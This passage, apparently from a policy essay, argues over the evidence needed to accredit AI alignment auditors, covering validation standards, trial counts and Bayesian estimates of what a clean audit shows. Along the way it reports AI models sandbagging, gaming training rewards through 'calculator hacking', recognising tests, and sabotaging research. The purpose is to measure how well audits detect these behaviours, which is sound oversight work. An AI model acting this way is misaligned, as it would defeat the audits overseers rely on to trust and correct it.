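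Auditors should also report results separately for each type of problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a way to detect sandbagging from unusual patterns of answers. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one genuine model in ten, the method caught 28 of 31 runs of a type the paper calls targeted but only 11 of 31 of a type it calls uniform, a difference that a combined score of 63% would hide.

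Agreement between independent auditors is evidence that a verdict doesn't depend on who reached it, if they examine the same model for the same problem without seeing each other's work. But high agreement can still mean little, because two auditors who each cleared 90% of models at random would agree 82% of the time.

Auditors who use the same AI system may also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the project described in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate sessions of Fable 5 checked an analysis by a model of the same family and found serious errors, including a false central claim. But according to the project's records, models from one family could overlook the same violations, so the researchers repeated two main analyses with a model from another family.

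Success on unplanted problems means finding a fault that arose in ordinary training and that somebody later confirmed. It is the most direct evidence that a method works on real models, but we can't calculate the method's sensitivity from it because nobody knows how many faults the auditor missed.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a new model wrote the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Before GPT-5.1 was released, an automated audit of these replies would have uncovered "calculator hacking", a new way in which the model gamed its training rewards. The team worked this out afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than an advance warning would have been.

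A fourth kind of evidence is how well an auditor performs when the model may recognise the test. An auditor can compare how often a model seems to suspect a test during the audit with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using an AI judge to count how often the model mentioned being tested. Leaving aside tests that try to break the model's safeguards, the rate was about the same in testing as in real use. Results from Williams and colleagues suggest that realistic prompts would have this effect, since their simulated conversations also raised far less suspicion than traditional tests. But both checks can miss suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. A stronger trial would use models trained to behave well whenever they suspect a test, and measure how many the auditor still catches.

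The fifth kind is a record of predicting how models behave after release. Before release, the auditor publishes a forecast of, for example, how often the model will lie about using a tool, and someone later compares it with what happens. This would reveal the kind of gap between benchmark scores and reliability that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

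OpenAI's simulation provides the best example of such a record so far. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, although it had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, the team looked at behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

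The team also badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues published both results, as accreditors should want auditors to do. They also got weaker but still useful forecasts from a public collection of chats, so outside auditors could make predictions without a developer's private records. They would still need the developer's figures to check those predictions.

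### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, lets a laboratory develop its own methods but requires it to validate them as thoroughly as their intended use requires. *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, quotes the standard's list of six validation techniques. A laboratory can use one or combine several.

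| Technique | What an alignment auditor could do now |
|---|---|
| Test against reference materials | Audit models with planted faults, mixed with clean ones |
| Assess what influences the result | Vary the target model, the time allowed and the AI judge |
| Test robustness | Change a setting slightly and see whether the verdict changes |
| Compare with other validated methods | Very little, because nobody has validated a method for finding hidden goals in frontier models |
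| Compare laboratories | Give several auditors the same model, if its developer agrees |
| Evaluate uncertainty | Report ranges for the detection and false-alarm rates |

OLAS accredits a laboratory for an in-house method only if the laboratory has finished validating it by the time of the inspection. The laboratory must keep a file that describes the method, its measured performance and the use it is fit for.

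An auditor could probably meet these requirements for a narrow claim, such as that its method finds planted flattery in versions of one open model at a stated rate, but it couldn't yet meet them for the claim that it finds hidden goals in frontier models. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) says that validation materials must be representative of what the laboratory routinely tests. It also warns that reference materials can understate the variation in real samples, and advises laboratories to consider naturally occurring ones. Alignment auditors have very few naturally occurring samples with known answers.

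The standard leaves a lot to the accreditor's judgement because it sets no minimum detection rate or number of trials. OLAS requires enough samples for the statistics a laboratory uses, but accepts fewer when samples are rare or expensive if the laboratory justifies the number and allows for it in its calculations. Under the Canadian guidance, the analyst agrees the criteria for fitness for purpose with whoever will use the results. If that is the developer, the two could agree on undemanding criteria, so the accreditor should set them itself.

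Another provision could entrench weak methods. According to European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, a laboratory that uses a standard method as intended only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If a standards body published a weak procedure for alignment audits, auditors could adopt it fairly cheaply, while a newcomer with a better method would have to pay for a full validation. An accreditor could reduce this advantage by treating each new generation of models as outside the procedure's original scope, which would require a new validation under the standard.

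Accreditors have some experience with open-ended searches. TheBigRedGuide published a call from UKAS, the British accreditor, for laboratories to join a pilot in non-targeted food testing, which looks for signs that a food isn't genuine without starting from one suspected adulterant.

Auditors could also be accredited as inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020. This standard leaves more room for professional judgement, which would suit an auditor who reads transcripts. ANAB (2026), an American accreditor, used it to accredit an Nvidia laboratory that inspects robots and other physical AI systems. But that laboratory checks systems against recognised safety requirements, and alignment auditors have no comparable requirements.

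### How many trials are enough

Three of the four teams in the 2025 auditing game succeeded. If we treat the teams as independent trials, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 19% to 99%, which is far too wide to justify accrediting a method.

Suppose an accreditor wants 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of problems. A method that finds exactly 90% would find all of *n* independent problems with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 problems and 4.7% for 29. A method that finds 29 out of 29 therefore meets the requirement. If the accreditor allows one miss, the test needs 46 problems.

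| Sensitivity to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 75% | 11 | 18 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

The same numbers apply to specificity, which is tested by counting false alarms on clean models. Showing that sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90% would take 58 models, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

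A strict test also fails some good methods. A method that finds 95% of problems has a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row. The accreditor should set the number of trials and permitted misses in advance, because otherwise an auditor could keep adding trials until the result happened to look good.

The trials must also be independent, and variants of one model usually aren't. For example, AuditBench's 56 main models contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in the same base model in four ways. An auditor who can recognise one version of a behaviour is more likely to recognise the other three.

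If the 56 models were independent, a perfect score would show a sensitivity of at least 94%. If the four versions of each behaviour always gave the same result, the models would count as only 14 trials, and a perfect score would show at least 80%. The right figure is probably between the two. Sheshadri and colleagues also used six of the behaviours to develop their tools, which leaves eight that weren't used in development. Running the agent 16 times on each model improved the estimate for that model but added no new test cases.

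To support a general claim about a method, an accreditor would need to test it on at least 29 different problems, preferably planted by several teams in several base models. Testing it on 29 different problems in one model would mainly show how well the method works on that model.

### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a serious problem, and a formula known as Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

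chance of a problem after a clean audit = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

Here *p* is the chance of a problem before the audit, *s* is the audit's sensitivity and *c* is its specificity. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows *p* for a frontier model.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, an audit with 90% specificity clears 810 of the 900 sound ones. If its sensitivity is 75%, it also clears 25 of the bad ones, so about 3% of the cleared models have a problem. If its sensitivity is only 20%, it clears 80 bad ones, and the share rises to about 9%. That is close to the 10% rate before the audit, so the public learns almost nothing from the result.

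A sensitivity of 20% is plausible. AuditBench's agents averaged 22% on their hardest group of models, and the three successes in four trials don't rule it out. With the same prior chance and specificity, the sensitivities within the interval for those trials would leave a chance of anywhere from about 0.1% to 9% after a clean audit.

A second clean audit helps if the auditors make different mistakes. With 75% sensitivity and independent errors, a second clean audit would lower the chance of a problem from 3% to below 1%. If both auditors always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 3%.

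The same calculation applies to false alarms. With 75% sensitivity, the audit flags 165 of the 1,000 models, and 75 of those flagged have a problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 had a problem, about 93% of the flags would be false. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found a similar problem among auditors looking for planted sabotage in records of AI research. Of the fixes that human auditors proposed with a stated confidence, 64 matched the sabotage and 195 didn't, and the auditors were only slightly more confident in the correct ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to penalise a developer immediately.

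Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether researchers understand work done by AI, calculates that if a quarter of audits would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If one in a hundred would fail, the same calculation gives 459 audits.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of a security firm, calculated how far a single result can shift a reasonable person's belief. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this limit and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A clean audit could therefore be good evidence that a model doesn't flatter its users but very weak evidence that it would never sabotage a laboratory.

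### Thresholds proposed so far

No standards body or government institute appears to have proposed a minimum sensitivity for alignment audits. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and misestimate the uncertainty.

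A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves out three things an alignment audit relies on: how to interpret results, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system fail), and tests of AI agents.

Researchers have set thresholds for their own studies. The sandbagging work used a 10% false-alarm rate, and the OpenAI team aimed to detect new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occurred at least about 3 times in 100,000 replies. These figures suited particular experiments, and nobody offered them as a standard for accrediting auditors.

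In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) propose a six-point check on evidence intended for use in assurance. When they applied it to their own audits of safety benchmarks, which covered two models and five benchmarks, no result earned the top rating, "confirmatory". Requiring such a check could at least stop auditors from presenting preliminary results as proof.

### Which evidence for which credential

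With no official thresholds to borrow, an accreditor can work backwards from what a credential would allow its holder to claim.

| Credential | Evidence needed first | What the holder could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entry on a register | None, but auditors publish the results they have | We have disclosed who we are and how we work |
| Skills certificate | A practical exam with planted problems and clean cases | This person can use current tools and weigh the results |
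| Accreditation for a named method | Enough independent trials on flawed and clean models, agreement between auditors, trials with models that recognise tests, and a check against known unplanted problems | This method finds this kind of problem in this kind of model at a stated rate |
| Legal protection after a clean audit | All five kinds, including correct predictions over several releases | The remaining risk is below a limit set in law |

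A register can open immediately. California's registry will require auditors to file their procedures, and the state could also ask for the number of trials, misses and false alarms behind each one. "None" would be an acceptable answer, and would help anyone choosing an auditor.

The examiner for a skills certificate judges a person, who may be excellent even if the best available tools are weak. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the exams be run by organisations that meet ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for bodies that run proficiency tests. Candidates could work on prepared transcripts and records, which cost much less than whole models, so an exam with dozens of cases is realistic. The exam should also score how confident candidates are in each answer, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the sabotage study.

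Examiners would need to keep the cases secret. NIST's new evaluation programme, described in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), tests models on data that their developers can't see. Its first tasks involve analysing images, but an examiner of auditors could use the same arrangement.

Accreditation for a method should require much more, but not necessarily 90% sensitivity. A method that reliably finds half of one kind of problem is useful alongside others, as long as the certificate states that rate and the models the auditor measured it on. The accreditor should also run the method on models known to have problems that nobody planted, such as the models that had learned Anthropic's login-screen hacks, and publish the result even if the method fails. Because there are so few such cases, this test would work better as a check for obvious blind spots than as a pass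 mark.

Legal protection can leave an injured person without compensation, so it needs the strongest evidence. Suppose legislators required a clean audit to leave at most a 1% chance of a serious problem. With the earlier illustrative inputs, the audit would need a sensitivity of about 92%, and showing that would take 36 independent trials without a miss. No published auditing game has shown anything close to that for problems a model has learned to conceal. A law that protected developers because a search for hidden goals found nothing would be premature.

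Other American regulators already expect this kind of evidence. Kalkar et al. note that drug regulators call for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and that nuclear regulators check computer models of reactor accidents against experiments.

Under SB 813, a court may weigh an audit but doesn't have to accept it, so the bill offers much less than full protection. A judge could ask for the method's measured error rates and give the audit little weight if the auditor had none. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors are also a separate matter, because a law can protect an honest auditor from being sued without treating the audit's result as proof that the model is safe.

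### Whether the evidence would come too late

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Frontier models also change within months, so a two-year validation could produce solid evidence about models no longer in use. A record of predictions about very rare events might never be long enough to show how accurate they are.

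This is a serious objection to demanding all five kinds of evidence before giving auditors any credential. It is much weaker if stronger credentials require more evidence. Registers and skills certificates could come first. Trials of a method could probably begin soon too, since Sheshadri and colleagues have already shown that one team can build dozens of test models from open ones. Legal protection might take years, but in the meantime auditors could still search for problems and developers could act on what they found.

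Supporters of early accreditation can reply that accredited auditors would produce the missing evidence. Ziosi et al. explain that California's SB 53 similarly requires disclosures now that can inform later policy. An accreditor could approve a method provisionally, on condition that auditors take blind trials every year, publish predictions and report the problems they missed.

If ten auditors used the same method and each examined three planted problems that no other auditor saw, they would produce 30 trials in a year, enough to test for 90% sensitivity. If all ten examined the same three models, the accreditor would learn a lot about how often auditors agree, but would have only three independent problems for testing sensitivity.

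Without such conditions, the reply is weak. Auditors have good commercial reasons to keep their failures quiet, and results scattered across confidential reports don't provide a measured error rate. The accreditor would have to collect and publish the results.

Provisional approval could also become permanent by default, as official recognition did for the credit rating agencies. It should lapse on a fixed date unless the trials support renewal. It shouldn't give developers legal protection in the meantime, because they would have a reason to defend the method even if the trials went badly.
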